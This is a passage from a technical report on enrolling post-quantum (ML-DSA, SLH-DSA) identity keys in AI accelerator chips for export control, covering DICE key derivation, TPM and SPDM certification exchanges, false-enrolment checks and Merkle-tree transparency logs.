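*Zirah* (Bin Junaid, 2026) tested the arrangement in the middle row of the table with inexpensive parts. Zirah is a small device that signs files twice, once with P-256 and once with ML-DSA-65. The P-256 key sits in an ATECC608, a widely sold secure element (a chip that stores keys and computes with them internally). The ATECC608 can't do lattice arithmetic, and its largest storage slot holds 416 bytes, about a tenth of an ML-DSA-65 private key. Zirah therefore stores the post-quantum key in the flash memory of an ordinary microcontroller.

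On an earlier board, before turning on the microcontroller's readout protection, Bin Junaid used a debugger to copy the ML-DSA key out of flash. The copied key produced a valid signature without the device, while the classical key stayed in the secure element. When Bin Junaid later moved the secure element to a new board, the classical identity moved with it, but the board had to generate a new post-quantum key.

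The copying took place with readout protection off, so it does not show that the protection can be broken, and Zirah is a single prototype. But readout protection is not very strong. Bin Junaid cites researchers who extracted firmware from protected microcontrollers of a related family. A post-quantum key enrolled this way would be easier to steal than the classical key it is meant to outlast.

Storing a seed, a 32-byte random value from which the full ML-DSA key can be recomputed, would help a little. The seed would fit easily into a 416-byte slot, but the secure element would still have to release it to the microcontroller whenever the device signed, so this would protect the key only between signatures.

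Physical attacks also matter for chips in the top row, since a smuggler has the chip on a bench. Chen and colleagues, whose experiment Bin Junaid describes, recovered a secret coefficient with 99.99% confidence from 157 power measurements of a similar microcontroller running unprotected ML-DSA code. The usual defence is masking, which splits each secret into random shares so that no single step handles the whole value. Zirah masks only the two most exposed multiplications, and Bin Junaid doesn't claim that it resists such attacks. A data-centre chip may have a hardened circuit for elliptic curves, but ML-DSA software added later would run outside that circuit and would need its own masking.

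### Random keys and derived keys

A chip can generate a random key once and keep it, or compute the same key from its device secret at every start.

| | Random key | Derived key |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Sound random source and protected storage | Device secret |
| If someone wipes the storage | Lost for good | Chip recomputes it |
| After a firmware update | Unchanged | Changes if the derivation includes a measurement of the updated code |
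| If the manufacturer kept copies of device secrets | Manufacturer doesn't learn the key | Manufacturer can compute the key |

Storing a randomly generated seed is often difficult because a security processor may have no rewritable memory of its own, only fuses and a flash chip elsewhere on the board. The processor can encrypt the seed with a symmetric key and store the result in that flash. The encryption should be as strong as the key it protects. *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Reddy, 2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, pairs ML-DSA-87 with AES-256 when a device exports a private key. But the symmetric key usually comes from the device secret, so random generation often needs a device secret anyway.

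Wiping is a more serious problem for export control than for ordinary security, because the owner may want the chip to drop out of the registry. The owner could erase the flash, and after the forgery date the chip could not enrol again. Erasing the flash does not destroy a derived key. If the chip has enough spare fuses, it could also burn a random 32-byte seed into them, which would make the key permanent and keep it unknown to the manufacturer.

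The last row of the table matters to governments that don't trust the manufacturer. If the factory injected the device secrets and kept a list, anyone who obtains the list can compute every derived key. A manufacturer can avoid this by having each chip generate its own device secret, but it must choose to do so before the chip leaves the factory.

For most accelerators with a suitable device secret, deriving the key is the better default, mainly because there is nothing to erase. The drawback arises when the firmware changes.

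### Derivation in DICE, step by step

TCG's standard method is the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE. It starts from the device secret and computes a new secret for each layer of firmware, mixing in a measurement of that layer. With S₀ as the device secret, Fᵢ as the firmware of layer i, H as a hash function and KDF as a key derivation function (a one-way function that turns one secret into another), the rule is:

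**Sᵢ₊₁ = KDF(Sᵢ, H(Fᵢ₊₁))**

1. The chip resets, and the boot ROM reads S₀. The hardware lets no later code read it.
2. The boot ROM hashes the first layer of updatable firmware, F₁, and computes S₁ = KDF(S₀, H(F₁)). It locks S₀ until the next reset, passes S₁ to F₁ and starts F₁.
3. F₁ hashes F₂, computes S₂ = KDF(S₁, H(F₂)), erases S₁ and starts F₂ with S₂. Later layers repeat the pattern.
4. The layer responsible for the post-quantum key computes a 32-byte seed from its own secret and a fixed label, for example seed = KDF(S₂, "ML-DSA-87 identity"). It runs the ML-DSA key generation procedure on that seed.

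The same chip with the same firmware derives the same key at every start, without storing it. If one bit of F₁ changes, H(F₁) changes, and so do S₁, S₂ and every key derived from them. F₂ can't compute what S₂ would have been under different firmware, because it never sees S₁. If a manufacturer discovers a leak in one release, this is useful because the next release automatically has new secrets. Whether this derivation still protects an enrolled key once an attacker can forge firmware depends on how much of the firmware the attacker can replace.

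It also causes a problem for chips already in service. On a DICE chip, the classical identity key is usually derived from S₁, and the manufacturer's certificate covers that key. If the manufacturer adds ML-DSA code to F₁, S₁ changes and the chip loses the old identity key, which it needs to certify the post-quantum key. If the manufacturer adds the code to F₂ instead, the chip keeps the old key, but the post-quantum key changes with every update to F₂.

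The manufacturer can avoid this by inserting a small new layer between F₁ and the old F₂ and never changing it again. At each start, the new layer derives the enrolled key and uses it to certify a temporary ML-DSA key for the firmware above, together with that firmware's measurement. Then it erases the enrolled key. The firmware above can change freely, but the new layer must be correct from the start, because fixing a bug in it would change the enrolled key. An H100 avoids half of the problem, since its identity key is in the fuses and doesn't depend on any measurement.

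Related schemes are already in use. AMD derives the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key in its server processors from a chip secret and the firmware's version numbers, so a version change gives the processor a new key, for which AMD issues a new certificate. TPMs compute their primary keys from an internal seed, and wolfSSL's software TPM does this for ML-DSA. Formal compliance is less certain, because the ML-DSA standard requires a fresh random seed from an approved generator, and a derived seed doesn't clearly meet that requirement. A manufacturer that needs government certification should resolve this before it ships the firmware.

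### Sizes and memory

Post-quantum keys and signatures are far larger than classical ones. The candidates for a chip are ML-DSA at three security levels, SLH-DSA in its compact "s" versions, and LMS, an older hash-based scheme common in firmware signing. The LMS figures come from Reddy, and the ML-DSA and SLH-DSA figures come from Vaccaro and colleagues. P-384, a classical scheme, is included for comparison.

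| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Private key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-384 | 96 | 48 | 96 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,560 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 4,032 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,896 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 64 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 48 | 96 | 16,224 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 128 | 29,792 |
| LMS (24-byte hashes, height 15) | 48 | 44 | 1,620 |

A chip can store an ML-DSA private key as a 32-byte seed at any security level. It must then expand the seed into the full key, which is quick for ML-DSA. Expansion is one-way, as Reddy points out, so a chip that keeps only the expanded key can't recover the seed. The seed needs the same protection as the expanded key.

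Working memory is a tighter limit than storage. An ML-DSA public key comes from the equation t = A·s₁ + s₂, where A is a public matrix and s₁ and s₂ are secret vectors of small numbers. Each entry is a polynomial with 256 coefficients. In ML-DSA-87 the matrix has 8 rows and 7 columns, and at 4 bytes per coefficient it fills 8 × 7 × 256 × 4 = 57,344 bytes. The private vectors add 23 polynomials, or 23,552 bytes. A simple implementation therefore needs about 79 KB of RAM to sign, not counting temporary values.

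A small security processor may not have that much memory to spare. Lazy expansion reduces the requirement by avoiding the need to store the whole matrix A. The chip generates one entry at a time from a short public seed, multiplies it, adds the product to a running total and discards the entry before generating the next. An earlier version of the draft, by Reddy, Wing and colleagues (2026), put the reduced requirement for ML-DSA-87 at around 12 KB. The October version drops that number and gives only a small fraction of 79 KB as the requirement when the private vectors are also packed tightly. This requires extra computation, including generating one temporary vector twice.

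Signing speed is unlikely to rule out many chips. ML-DSA discards any candidate signature that could leak information about the key and tries again. ML-DSA-87 needs 3.9 attempts on average, and 99% of its signatures take 16 or fewer. Zirah's microcontroller, running at 168 MHz, took a median of 157 milliseconds to produce a masked ML-DSA-65 signature, which is fast enough for a chip that proves its identity a few times a day.

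Reddy also describes saving memory by hashing the message outside the security processor and passing in only the hash. This suits a signing service that trusts the computer sending the requests. An attestation key should not work this way, because a dishonest host could submit the hash of a false report and get a genuine signature on it.

### The lattice result of November 2026

ML-DSA is the obvious choice for daily use because it is fast, fairly compact and already part of the TPM standards. On 30 November 2026, two days before the NSA's warning about classical cryptography, Anthropic published results relevant to the mathematics underlying ML-DSA.

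ML-DSA's equation would be easy to solve without s₂, which adds small errors to every value. Finding the secrets despite the errors amounts to finding unusually short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The polynomials give that lattice extra structure and make keys smaller, because one polynomial of 256 coefficients represents a 256 × 256 block of numbers. Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits this structure, which cryptographers had assumed gave an attacker little help.

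The most careful public account is the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group is an independent panel, and several of its members had had access to the results since 16 November. For polynomials with n coefficients and a lattice built from k components, the algorithm takes about n^(poly(k)·log n) steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed and n grows, the running time is quasi-polynomial, which grows far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers expected.

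The formula is of little use for n = 256 without its hidden factors. If the exponent were just log₂ n, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, which would seriously threaten ML-DSA. The panel estimated the actual number of quantum operations and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions, including ML-DSA-44. Older attacks need far fewer operations than this and are already far out of reach. NIST's standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by increasing k, so the stronger versions don't move toward the larger n where the new algorithm has its advantage.

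Commentators disagreed about how bad the news was. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) said that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", but accepted that the method is impractical. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) emphasised that the attacks need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. Both can be right, because Aaronson describes what happens as n grows without limit and Cloudflare describes the versions people use. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) advised organisations already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, since a rushed change of keys is more likely to cause harm.

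The panel considers improvements to the attack likely soon, but nobody knows whether they will reduce the resources needed at n = 256. It still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the classical systems. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, but the panel mentions separate recent work that gives slightly faster attacks of this kind on structured lattices, again in the limit of large sizes.

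The panel advises using the highest level an application can support, which for enrolment means ML-DSA-87. Its public key is about 1,300 bytes larger than that of ML-DSA-44, and each signature is about 2,200 bytes larger, but its larger k raises the exponent in the new attack. The extra bytes are worth it because the chip may never be able to replace the key.

### A hash-based key as insurance

Other post-quantum schemes have failed more abruptly. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for standardisation that used a different kind of mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that no production system used. Neither attack works on ML-DSA, but both are reasons not to depend on one family of schemes for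 the next fifteen years.

If ML-DSA weakens gradually, an enrolled chip can use its ML-DSA key to certify a replacement while people still trust that key, just as it used its classical key to certify the ML-DSA key. But if ML-DSA breaks suddenly after classical signatures have also failed, the chip would have no trustworthy key to sign with. A second key, enrolled alongside the ML-DSA key and relying only on hash functions for its security, would cover that case. It would add no new mathematical assumption, because the public record of enrolments will rely on hashes anyway.

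LMS has the smallest signatures of the hash-based options but suits this job badly. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and using the same key twice allows forgeries. The chip therefore needs a reliable counter that nobody can wind back, and having to store that counter removes the main benefit of deriving keys without storage. The version in the table can sign 32,768 times, which is enough for less than four years of hourly attestations. Creating its key pair takes about 25 million hash computations, because the chip must build every one-time key to calculate the public key.

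SLH-DSA needs no counter, and its public key is tiny. Creating an SLH-DSA-256s key takes roughly 250,000 hashes, and each signature takes about three million. On a 168 MHz processor, at an assumed 10,000 cycles per hash (plausible for software on a small core), creating the key would take about 15 seconds and each signature about three minutes. That is too slow for routine checks but tolerable for a spare key that may never sign anything, or may sign once to certify a successor. An attacker also has fewer chances to measure a key that rarely enters memory.

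The spare key protects only against a mathematical break. Malicious firmware that could read one private key could probably read the other, and the additional code takes up space and may contain bugs. Even so, on a chip with a device secret, the spare requires only one more label in the derivation, 64 more bytes for the classical key to certify, and at most a few minutes of computing. Chips without room for both algorithms should enrol with ML-DSA-87 alone, because the risk to the classical signature from waiting for better firmware is greater than the risk to ML-DSA from the lattice result.

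## Certifying the new key with the old one

To link a new key to the chip's existing identity, a registrar checks the chip's classical signature on the new public key, then issues a certificate for the key that doesn't rely on classical cryptography. The registrar could be the manufacturer, the owner or a government body.

### The exchange, message by message

1. **Challenge.** The registrar sends the chip a fresh random number, typically 32 bytes long.
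2. **Statement.** The chip's firmware creates the post-quantum key pair and assembles a statement, M, that describes it.
3. **Signatures.** The chip signs M with its classical key and again with the new key. It returns M, both signatures and the classical key's certificate chain.
4. **Checks.** The registrar checks the certificate chain as it would for an ordinary attestation. It verifies both signatures, confirms that M contains the right challenge, and compares the measurement with the manufacturer's list. It also searches its records for the same chip and the same new key.
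5. **Certificate.** An authority with a post-quantum key signs a certificate that links the new public key to the chip.

The statement has six fields:

**M = (purpose, challenge, chip identity, new public key, firmware measurement, key properties)**

The purpose is a fixed label meaning "enrolment". The key properties record whether the chip generated the new private key internally, whether it can be exported and, for a derived key, which inputs it was derived from. A chip that also enrols a spare SLH-DSA key lists both public keys and adds a third signature.

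| Part of the reply | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Someone could pass off a signature made for another purpose as an enrolment |
| Challenge | Someone who controlled the chip briefly last year could submit a statement prepared then |
| Chip identity | Someone could reuse the new key's signature under a different chip's name |
| New public key | Someone could substitute another key after the chip has signed |
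| Firmware measurement | The registrar can't tell which firmware wrote the statement, or find the affected entries when a flaw emerges |
| Key properties | A key that anyone can copy looks the same as one that can't leave the chip |
| Classical signature | Anyone could claim to be the chip |
| New key's signature | The chip could enrol a public key without having the private key |

The statement M has to name the chip, even though the classical certificate already does. Suppose a smuggler has extracted chip Y's classical key and wants chip X, now abroad, to pass as Y. Chip X produces a statement containing its new public key and signs it with both its new private key and its classical key. If the statement names no chip, the smuggler can replace X's classical signature with one made using Y's key and submit the result. Both signatures are valid, so the registry lists X's new key under Y,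 and an inspector who later tests chip X by hand would conclude that it was Y. Requiring M to name the chip prevents this, because X's firmware won't sign a statement that names Y.

The firmware itself must fill in every field except the challenge. Otherwise, the host computer could describe a key in its own memory as a protected key inside the chip.

On an H100, the signature on M would probably come from the attestation key rather than the device identity key. The chain of evidence would then have one more link, so the registrar would also have to keep the attestation key's certificate.

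### Key certification in TPMs

TPMs have long had commands for most of this exchange. A TPM can use one of its keys to sign a description of another. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* explains that this lets a certificate authority that trusts the first key rely on the second never leaving the TPM. The description contains the second key's "name", a hash of its public key and attributes. One attribute records whether the TPM itself generated the key's secret.

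With a related command, the TPM can also show that the key is new. The verifier supplies a random number, and the signed result proves that the TPM created the key after receiving it, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025). Every statement of this kind includes the TPM's firmware version. A version number is weaker evidence than a hash, but it lets the registrar reject releases with known flaws.

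All this requires an old key that can sign. Most TPMs have an endorsement key that identifies them but can only decrypt. For these, the standard method is credential activation:

1. The host computer sends the certificate authority the public part of a new key and the certificate of the endorsement key.
2. The authority encrypts a secret to the endorsement key and ties it to an exact description of the new key.
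3. The TPM decrypts the secret only if it holds a key that matches the description.
4. The host returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate.

According to a guide that Debian distributes, credential activation proves that the new key has acceptable properties and is in the same TPM as the endorsement key. It does not reveal the firmware version, so the Trusted Computing Group published a variant in October 2025. In the variant, the verifier encrypts a one-time symmetric key to the endorsement key. The TPM imports the symmetric key and uses it to authenticate a statement that describes the new key and includes the firmware version.

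Either method can satisfy the registrar, but neither leaves evidence that a third party can check later. In credential activation, the TPM's answer is a secret that the authority chose. In the variant, the verifier also has the symmetric key and could have written the statement itself. A government examining such an entry in 2035 would have to trust the registrar. A signature from a certified classical key is much better evidence, if someone can show that it was made before the forgery date.

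Some TPMs in AI systems already have a suitable signing key. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes the TPMs in the switch trays, or networking units, of the company's server racks. NVIDIA certifies an attestation key in each TPM through a chain that runs from its root, through an intermediate authority for TPMs, to an authority at the facility that provisions the tray. The TPM's manufacturer separately certifies the endorsement key. If a TPM has only an endorsement key, the registrar can first use credential activation to certify a classical attestation key, which then signs the statement about the post-quantum key. This leaves a lasting signature, but the certification of the attestation key still depends on the registrar's honesty.

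A TPM upgraded to version 1.85 of the TPM Library should enrol an ML-KEM endorsement key along with its ML-DSA key, so that it can still complete credential activation after classical encryption is broken.

### SPDM, the protocol between server components

Accelerators and network cards generally identify themselves through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. A requester, such as the host processor or a management controller, sends commands, and the device responds. The device keeps its certificate chains in numbered slots.

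DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) lists what each version added. The additions relevant to enrolment are:

| SPDM version | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Device authentication and signed measurements |
| 1.1 | Secure sessions |
| 1.2 | Installing certificates, and splitting large messages into chunks |
| 1.3 | Several key pairs in one device |
| 1.4 | ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and ML-KEM, with a separate bank of up to eight slots for each signature algorithm |

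Version 1.4 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* dates from May 2025, so older devices would need to receive support for it in the same firmware update as the post-quantum algorithm. Chunking lets devices with small buffers receive large messages in pieces. In the specification's example, a device that can accept only 266 bytes at a time receives an 800-byte message in four pieces.

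To enrol a key, the requester would first request information about the device's key pairs. The device returns each pair's algorithms and slots, and indicates whether it can generate a new pair on request. The requester then requests a certificate signing request (CSR), which contains a public key and is signed with the matching private key. The requester installs the resulting certificate in a slot.

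The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, points out that only the new key signs the CSR, so nothing in the request shows which device produced it. A dishonest host could answer the CSR command with a CSR for a key in its own memory.

Running the command inside a secure session that the chip has authenticated with its classical key would reassure the registrar. But the registrar would have no proof to show anyone else, because both sides know the symmetric keys that protect the session's messages.

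SPDM 1.4 has no hybrid mode, so the two sides must agree on a single signature algorithm for each connection. A chip could authenticate itself with P-384 in one connection and with ML-DSA in the next, but nothing would prove that the same chip had answered both times, so that proof has to be in the signed content.

The Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, Broadcom, Google and NVIDIA, has drafted a command that does this. The requester sends a 32-byte random number, names the key pair it wants to certify, and chooses the certificate slot whose attestation key should sign. The device puts the certificate signing request (CSR) for that key pair in an envelope with the random number and signs the envelope with the attestation key. For enrolment, the new post-quantum key would sign the CSR and the classical key would sign the envelope.

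This is the closest published match to the exchange above, with a few differences:

- The draft lets a device fill the inner signature with zeros if it can't sign a CSR with the key in question. A registrar should reject these, because they don't prove that the chip has the private key.
- The envelope lists some of the inputs to the new key's derivation, such as the owner's fuses or the first updatable firmware, but it has no field showing whether anything can export the key.
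- The envelope contains no separate measurement. The registrar has to take it from the attestation key's certificates, which on many chips identify the firmware, or request signed measurements separately.
- The draft builds on SPDM 1.3 and doesn't explain how a connection that uses P-384 should request a CSR for an ML-DSA key.

The keys, signatures and certificates fit within the 65,535 bytes that the command's two-byte length field allows. An ML-DSA-87 public key, its signature and a P-384 signature total 2,592 + 4,627 + 96 = 7,315 bytes. For SLH-DSA-256s, the total is 64 + 29,792 + 96 = 29,952 bytes. The certificates add a few kilobytes.

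### What the certificates can carry

SPDM devices and most certificate authorities use the X.509 certificate format, which has two newer features that look suited to enrolment. One links a new certificate to an older one, and the other combines a classical and a post-quantum key.

*Related Certificates for Use in Multiple Authentications within a Protocol* (Becker, Guthrie and Jenkins, 2025), published as RFC 9763, defines a way to link a new certificate to an existing one. Three NSA authors wrote it with the move to post-quantum cryptography in mind. Someone who holds a classical certificate A and wants a post-quantum certificate B sends a request containing A's issuer and serial number, the current time, and a signature over these fields made with A's private key. The certificate authority checks that the time is recent and the signature is valid, then puts a hash of the entire certificate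 A into certificate B.

The old key's signature doesn't cover the new public key. Someone who copied that signature while it was fresh could put it in a request for a different key, unless the body that submits requests to the authority prevented this. The authority's certificate would still link the two keys after the forgery date, but the chip's signature would prove only that the chip made some request at a certain time. A registrar should therefore have the chip sign the full statement M and use the standard only for the hash in the finished certificate.

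RFC 9763 also applies only to end-entity certificates, the last in a chain. When a chip's identity key certifies an attestation key, DMTF treats the identity key's certificate as a certificate authority's, so RFC 9763 doesn't cover it. The registrar could link the new certificate to the attestation key's certificate instead, but on many chips the attestation key's certificate changes with the firmware. A private extension holding the hash of the identity certificate would be simpler.

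*Use of Remote Attestation with Certification Signing Requests* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig et al., 2026) proposes a standard way for a certificate signing request (CSR) to include evidence about where the private key is. Under this draft, an ordinary CSR could carry both the measurement and the key properties.

Composite certificates are less useful here. *Composite ML-DSA for use in X.509 Public Key Infrastructure and CMS* (Ounsworth, Gray and colleagues, 2025) combines ML-DSA with RSA or an elliptic curve to protect against a break or a serious bug in ML-DSA. The internet standards body approved a later version in April 2026 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2026). A composite certificate treats the two halves as one new key, so it doesn't link a new key to an old identity. Once classical signatures have failed, a composite signature is only as strong as its ML-DSA half. The registrar's own authority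 might still use a composite certificate, since a bug in its ML-DSA software would affect every chip it had certified.

### Steps that rely on classical encryption

Parts of the exchange use classical encryption as well as classical signatures:

- **Credential activation and its variant.** The registrar encrypts a secret to the TPM's endorsement key. Someone who has broken that key can decrypt the secret and answer without the TPM. A short time limit on replies doesn't help, because the endorsement key never changes and an attacker can break it in advance.
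- **Installing the certificate.** Outside a trusted environment, DMTF requires a secure session for this step. Version 1.4 can set up the session with ML-KEM, but older versions use Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which a quantum computer can also break. An attacker could then tamper with the slots, but couldn't change what the chip had already signed.
- **The connection to the registrar.** An ordinary encrypted web connection may use classical keys too. Tampering here could block an enrolment. It couldn't alter M unless the attacker could also forge the chip's signature.

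The registrar must therefore finish credential activation before anyone can break the endorsement key.

An attacker would gain little by recording these messages to decrypt years later, because a challenge is useless once the registrar has closed the session. But any secret that stays valuable would be at risk. If a manufacturer generated the new private key on a server and sent it to the chip under classical encryption, an eavesdropper could store the message now and recover the key later. This is another reason for the chip to create the key itself.

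### Who can enrol a chip

Anyone can act as registrar if the chip's firmware supports the exchange and verifiers will accept the certificates, but some manufacturers control which certificates a part will hold. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), the separate security chips on some of the company's boards all have certificates that lead to an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA doesn't support alternatives. NVIDIA's *Certificates* (2026) places the chain in slot 0, which DMTF advises changing only in a trusted environment such as a secure factory. These documents concern NVIDIA's external security chips and network devices, so they don't show what the root of trust inside an accelerator would accept.

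An owner or government that wants to enrol one of these parts can ask NVIDIA to issue the post-quantum certificate, or it can issue its own and keep it outside the chip. The second option works because a verifier can get the certificate from a registry instead of a slot. The chip still has to create the key and sign M, so either option requires firmware from NVIDIA.

Newer designs give owners more control. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* describes the certificate slots for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their processors. Slot 0 belongs to the vendor and is read-only, slot 2 is for the owner, and slot 3 is for a tenant who rents the machine. The owner checks the device through the vendor's slot, then asks the device for a certificate signing request (CSR) in a signed envelope, issues a certificate, installs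 it in slot 2 and reads it back to check it.

Anyone may request a CSR from Caliptra, but installing a certificate requires authorisation. Otherwise an attacker could install rogue certificates, lock the rightful owner out of a slot, or wear out the flash memory by writing to it repeatedly. CHIPS Alliance considered a simpler rule, under which the owner would install certificates in a secure facility and then permanently lock the device. It rejected this because devices change owners and tenants need to install certificates in working data centres.

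One reason the Open Compute Project gives for owners to issue certificates applies equally to enrolment. An owner has to trust the vendor's certificates when it issues its own, but that trust is "point-in-time", so if someone later compromises the vendor's signing keys, the owner can still recognise the devices it has already certified. The draft addresses stolen or misused keys, but verifiers would be in the same position if a forger computed the vendor's private key from the public one.

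An owner's certificate is enough for a cloud company that wants to recognise its own machines. In export control, the owner may be the suspect, so a regulator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the owner. The regulator may not want to depend entirely on the manufacturer either. One solution is for the regulator and the manufacturer to both contribute to the challenge. The manufacturer chooses a random number r₁, the regulator chooses r₂, and the chip signs their hash, H(r₁, r₂). Each party then knows that the statement is fresh, and each can keep its own copy and issue its own certificate.

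### False enrolments

An entry can be false even if every signature in the enrolment is valid. The registrar has a check for each way this can happen, but every check has limits.

| False enrolment | Check that can reveal it | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses an extracted classical key away from the chip | A second enrolment under the same identity, or physical inspection | The genuine chip never enrols and nobody inspects it |
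| Someone generated the new key outside the chip | Signed key properties, and a search for the same public key elsewhere | The firmware is dishonest and the key appears only once |
| Vulnerable firmware signed the statement | Comparison of the measurement with lists of flawed releases, now and later | Nobody has found the flaw |
| Two chips claim one identity | Two different new keys under one classical key | One of the chips never enrols |
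| Someone invented a chip by forging a manufacturer's certificate | The manufacturer's own list of the chips it made | The manufacturer kept no list |

Researchers have physically extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, so a valid classical signature doesn't prove that the chip produced it. An attacker with an extracted key can sign any statement, including one that certifies a new key that exists only in software. If the genuine chip enrols as well, the registrar sees two new keys for one identity. But whoever extracted the key probably has the chip and can keep it from enrolling. A regulator could require the chips at greatest risk of diversion to enrol in front of an inspector.

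Owners can also reduce the risk from attacks earlier in the supply chain. Caliptra derives one of its identity keys from the device secret and extra random bits that the owner can set in the fuses on delivery. As the Open Compute Project explains, someone who copied the device secret before delivery can't compute that key. An accelerator with spare fuses could derive its post-quantum key the same way, but this would not stop someone who attacked the chip after delivery.

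Generating keys outside the chip has caused problems in practice. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card: Security Flaws in Key Management* (2020), Arnis Parsovs analysed the public certificates of Estonia's national identity cards. The manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the cards, contrary to the security requirements, and had put the same private key into the cards of different people. Parsovs found this by searching the certificates for repeated public keys. A chip registrar can easily run the same search on every new enrolment, but it can't detect a copied key that has been enrolled only once.

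A registrar that receives two new keys for the same identity needs a rule for resolving the conflict. If it always accepts the first, a forger can succeed by enrolling before the real chip, and if it always accepts the latest, a forger can replace a genuine entry at any time. Suspending both keys until someone has examined the chip is safer. The conflict may have an innocent explanation, such as a chip that lost its stored key and enrolled again. A chip that still has its first enrolled key can avoid the dispute by using that key to sign the replacement.

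Flawed firmware is probably the most common problem, and the recorded measurement limits how many chips have to enrol again. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 chips and the manufacturer finds a serious flaw in a release that 30,000 of them were running when they enrolled. If the registry kept the measurements, only those 30,000 have to update and enrol again, which they can do if classical signatures are still sound. Without the measurements, all 100,000 have to do so. After the forgery date, someone would have to inspect the chips by hand, either 30,000 with the measurements or 100,000 without them.

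The registrar must also revoke the first set of keys. On a chip that derives keys from its firmware, a firmware update changes the key, but the Open Compute Project warns that the old certificate works again if the earlier firmware is restored.

The last row of the table is the easiest for a manufacturer to deal with. The manufacturer certified every chip's public key at the factory, so it should be able to supply a complete list of those keys. An imaginary chip with a forged certificate won't be on the list. The manufacturer needs to fix the list's contents before the forgery date, for the same reason that the registrar needs to fix the date of each enrolment.

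### Earlier re-keying in the field

The nearest precedent for an emergency replacement began in 2017, when *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed that a widely used library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak RSA keys. An attacker could compute a 2048-bit private key from the public key with at most about 141 processor-years of work, or up to roughly $40,000 of rented computing. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected TPMs as well as smart cards. Computer makers issued new TPM firmware, but owners also had to replace any keys the old firmware had generated.

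Estonia had about 750,000 affected identity cards. The government suspended their certificates in November 2017 and gave people until the end of March 2018 to renew them, either online or at a service point. The cards already supported elliptic curves, so they generated new elliptic-curve keys on the same hardware. This shows that an issuer can re-key hundreds of thousands of secure chips within months. But Estonia had advantages that a chip registrar may lack. Cardholders wanted working cards, and anyone who had trouble could visit an office and prove their identity in person.

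Google changed how Android phones get their attestation keys for a different reason. To protect privacy, manufacturers used to install the same key in large batches of phones, often 100,000 at a time, so a single leaked key could force Google to revoke a whole batch. Max Bires described the replacement in *Upgrading Android Attestation: Remote Provisioning* (2022). Each phone generates its own permanent key pair in the factory, and the manufacturer sends only the public key to Google. The phone later uses the permanent key to request short-lived certificates for new attestation keys. Google made the system optional in Android 12 and required it for phones launched with Android 13.

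Android's routine resembles enrolment because a permanent key in the device authenticates newer keys and a central service certifies them. But the phones shipped with the necessary keys and software, whereas a deployed accelerator has to receive the software in an update, and its permanent key is the one that will become insecure.

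## Recording enrolled keys so that later forgeries cannot be backdated

Suppose that in 2035 a smuggler computes chip X's classical private key from its public key. The smuggler creates an ML-DSA key on a laptop and writes an enrolment statement that describes it as a protected key inside chip X. The smuggler then backdates the statement to December 2026 and signs it with the classical key. Chip X could have produced the same signature, so nobody can tell from the statement alone that it is false.

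The challenge in the statement doesn't prove when the statement was made, because the smuggler can pick any 32 bytes and claim that a registrar sent them in 2026. The registrar's certificate is stronger evidence, because the smuggler can't forge its post-quantum signature. But the registrar can issue a certificate with any date, and so can anyone who steals its key or can give it orders. Proof that an enrolment is old therefore requires a record of when the statement existed, and people must be able to check that record without trusting the registrar.

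### How a hash tree fixes a list

A registrar could hash its entire list of enrolments every day and publish the result. Any later addition, change or deletion would produce a different hash. But to check a single chip, a verifier would have to download the whole list. Transparency logs avoid this by arranging hashes of the entries in a Merkle tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines such a log for website certificates and notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

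The log hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, the root. With H as the hash function and ‖ meaning "followed by", the two rules are:

**Hash of an entry = H(0 ‖ entry)**

**Hash of a pair = H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)**

The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. A log of seven chips, numbered 0 to 6, looks like this:

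```
                   root
                /        \
          H0123            H456
         /     \          /    \
      H01       H23     H45     H6
      / \       / \     / \     |
    H0   H1   H2   H3  H4  H5   |
    |    |    |    |   |   |    |
    0    1    2    3   4   5    6     (chips)
```

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the tree. For chip 3 it consists of three hashes: H2, H01 and H456. A verifier who has chip 3's entry and the root checks the proof as follows:

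1. Hash the entry to get H3.
2. Combine H2 and H3 to get H23.
3. Combine H01 and H23 to get H0123.
4. Combine H0123 and H456, and compare the result with the root.

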